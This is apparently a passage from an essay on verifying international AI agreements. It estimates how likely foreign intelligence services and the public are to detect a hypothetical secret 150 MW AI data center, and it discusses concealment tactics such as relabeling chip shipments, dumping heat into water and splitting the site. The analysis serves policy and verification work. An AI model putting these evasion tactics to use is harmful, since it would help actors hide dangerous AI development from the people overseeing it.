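One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that researchers may publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happens, the sites that matter could be far too small for a satellite to find. Astral Codex Ten accepts that an agreement between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Another commenter thought that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more computing capacity and knowledge than outsiders could.

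### Combining several signals

Suppose an observer has five independent sources: satellite images, electricity data, trade records, the press and informants. If each has the same chance p of revealing a site, the chance that at least one of n sources does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The mathematical case for combining methods is that if five independent sources each have a 40% chance of detecting a data center, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

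But the sources are not independent if one government controls several of them. A state that keeps permits secret can also withhold grid data, falsify customs records and threaten journalists. If five such sources are equivalent to two independent ones, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

The average can also hide the most worrying case. Suppose half of the governments that host secret sites are careless, so each source has a 70% chance of revealing the site, and half are strict, so each source has only a 10% chance. The average is still 40% per source, but five sources would reveal a careless government's site 99.8% of the time and a strict government's site only 41% of the time. An observer worried about a strict government should use the 41% figure.

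A building that looks ordinary in satellite images may still draw an unusual amount of power, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent. In an uncooperative country, however, outsiders may have no power data, in which case combining the two methods is no better than using images alone.

Records kept in other countries are the best addition to satellite images because the host government doesn't control them. These include a chip maker's sales ledger, a turbine factory's order book and a foreign bank's files. The site's foreign backers may still falsify the information that goes into them.

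Signals can also be worth more together than the formula suggests. A shipping record that names a province gives an analyst a reason to study images that nobody had looked at, as happened when American intelligence narrowed its search for the Syrian reactor to one region.

### A 150 MW site, quarter by quarter

This section uses a hypothetical data center with 150 MW of facility power in a poor country. The country's electricity demand peaks at 800 MW and falls to 400 MW at night, and its economy produces $20 billion a year. A foreign sponsor pays for the project and the host government keeps it secret, but the builders put up a normal building with a grid connection and don't disguise it. Construction takes 18 months.

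At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site has 107 MW of IT power, enough for about 52,000 B300s (about 133,000 H100-equivalents). The table shows who could see each stage and who would probably be looking.

| Quarter | Work on the site | Who could see it | Who would be looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Land clearing, fences, access road | Villagers, local officials, users of free satellite images | Hardly anyone |
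| 2 | Foundations | Builders, buyers of 50 cm images | Nobody without a lead |
| 3 | Steel frame, new power line | The utility, line contractors, the utility's lenders | Lenders, to protect their loans |
| 4 | Roof, substation | Users of free satellite images | Anyone running an automated search there |
| 5 | Chillers and generators | Equipment makers, port workers, buyers of 30 cm images | Analysts with a lead |
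| 6 | Chips arrive, first tests | Exporters, airlines, airport workers | Export officials, intelligence services |
| 7 | Partly running | Grid engineers, thermal satellites | Intelligence services, neighboring grid operators |
| 8 | Close to full load | Electricity customers, if there are blackouts | Embassies, local reporters |

The site is visible during the first year, but nobody has much reason to look at it. The manufacturers of its electrical transformers learn about the project first, but three or four large transformers are an ordinary purchase for a country short of electricity. The building first becomes identifiable as a data center in high-resolution images in the fifth quarter, when the chillers and generators are installed.

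The chips are much harder to explain. At 72 per rack, 52,000 chips would fill about 730 racks. If each rack weighs 1.4 tonnes, they would weigh about 1,000 tonnes in total, or ten full loads for a large cargo plane. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, the chips would cost $1.6 to $2.6 billion, or 8 to 13% of the country's annual output.

The host government can leave a shipment out of its own trade statistics but can't delete it from the exporting country's. Smugglers can falsify the exporting country's figures by mislabeling the goods, and CNAS cites reports of sellers relabeling chip shipments as tea or toys.

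The large payments needed for a secret data center could also attract attention. American banks must report suspicious transactions to a government agency, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a bribery investigation in which one such report led to seizures of more than $100 million. A sponsor that pays through its own state bank would avoid most of this scrutiny.

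Once running, the site draws 90 to 120 MW on average, or 22 to 30% of what the country otherwise uses at night. The utility's engineers couldn't miss that, though the government may forbid them to publish it. If the country has little power to spare, the new load would cause blackouts or force it to import electricity. Residents would notice the blackouts without knowing the cause, and engineers in the neighboring country would see the imports.

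People may be the weakest point in the secret. If 3,000 workers pass through the site, about as many as Stargate Abilene had at one time, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of telling an outsider about it, then

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

For 30 people the same calculation gives 3%. Most of the 3,000 know only that they are working on a large building full of cables and cooling pipes, but that is enough for an analyst to know where to look. Their chances of talking are also not independent, since the same guards and the same fear keep all of them quiet.

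Rewards could make it more likely that someone reports a secret data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A much smaller sum would tempt a construction worker, but an informant in an authoritarian country could risk prison or worse.

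*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that an AI company could keep its research secret more easily by replacing many of its staff with AI systems, which cannot leave their workplace and are easy to monitor. Fewer people would then know what the chips are doing, but just as many would be needed to pour the concrete and install the chillers. The change would therefore reduce the chance of an informant revealing the site's purpose much more than the chance of one revealing its location.

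There are no records from which to calculate the overall odds, so the ranges below are rough judgments. "Noticed" means only that somebody has marked the site as worth investigating.

| Time since land clearing | Noticed by at least one foreign intelligence service | Noticed publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, roof finished | 40–60% | 15–30% |
| 18 months, opening | 75–90% | 30–50% |
| 24 months | 85–95% | 45–65% |

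The figures in the intelligence column are high mainly because of the chip purchase. Several governments already watch for diverted chips, and they can photograph a suspect site repeatedly. The public figures are lower because open-source researchers work mostly from announcements and news, and a secret project would produce little of either. The discovery of China's silo fields suggests that even the public figures could be too low, but American intelligence took four or five years to notice the Syrian reactor building, which suggests that both columns could be too high.

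### How the odds change with the site

If the host government cooperates with the search, a site of this size would almost certainly be found once it connects to the grid, because the utility would have a customer that uses as much electricity as a city. Investigators could compare the site's permits, customs declarations and electricity bills, then go inside. The government is likely to cooperate if a company or criminal group is hiding the site from it as well.

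A site that generates its own power may be easier to find from abroad, because an outsider can see the power plant's hot exhaust and fuel deliveries, unless the power comes from an existing dam or nuclear reactor. Koopmanschap and Barten call it relatively straightforward to defeat power monitoring at any scale, since such a site doesn't appear in the grid's figures. But an outsider couldn't read those figures in an uncooperative country anyway.

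If the builder uses an existing industrial site, there may be no land clearing, new roof or new substation to notice. The builder still has to add cooling equipment, but a few dozen new machines at an old factory attract less attention than a new building in a field. An underground site hides more, although digging leaves tunnel entrances and piles of earth, and the facility must still release its heat.

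*Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that a builder could release the heat into a large body of water. An observer would then lose much of the evidence from chillers and thermal images and have to rely on chip records, financial records and informants. An intelligence service might have a 40 to 70% chance of noticing such a site before it opens, and the public might not learn of it for years. That range is even more of a guess than the others, since Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as under-investigated.

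If the builder divides the site into fifteen smaller ones, each would draw about 10 MW, a size that is harder to detect by satellite. But if searchers have an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they have a 79% chance of finding at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because sites that share a disguise tend to be found or missed together. One discovery would also reveal only a fifteenth of the computing capacity, unless shared suppliers or staff led investigators to the rest.

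Splitting the data center across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips the builder has to buy, so chip records remain just as useful. It also makes training harder, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized training run at about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. That gap is reassuring for now, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that distributed training will improve. A group that only wants to run many copies of a finished model has much less need to link its sites.

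### From noticing to acting in time

The host government could build the data center openly and hide only who uses it. It could announce a national cloud-computing center and invite reporters to the opening. The site would be publicly known from the first day, and satellite images would confirm the official story. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point about companies, whose data centers look much the same whether they serve ordinary customers or run powerful internal AI systems.

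To identify the user, investigators would need to learn who paid for the chips, who operates them and what they run. An implausible explanation of how the chips are used can help investigators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations. A national cloud center with 52,000 of the best available chips would also seem odd in a country with few software companies, but the government could say it planned to rent the chips to foreigners, which is a real business.

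The chances of these steps multiply. Suppose there is an 85% chance that an intelligence service notices the site by the time it opens, a 50% chance that it then identifies the user soon enough to matter, and a 50% chance that governments then agree on a response and carry it out in time. The chance that all three happen is

0.85 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 21%

The last two figures are only illustrative, but they show how a site can be very likely to attract notice and still likely to achieve its purpose.

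There would also be little time to act. If all its chips started at once and reached 40% utilization, the site would pass 10²⁷ operations, the loosest of the proposed training limits, about 110 days after opening, between the 21st and 22nd months after land clearing. American agencies needed at least about a year to work out what the Syrian building was. If identifying the data center's user also took a year, and a response took three more months, somebody would have to notice the site by about the seventh month, when the steel frame was just starting to go up.

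Governments may also wait for evidence that the builder can't explain away, as American officials did with Fordow. With a data center, they might not get that evidence until after the planned computation was finished.
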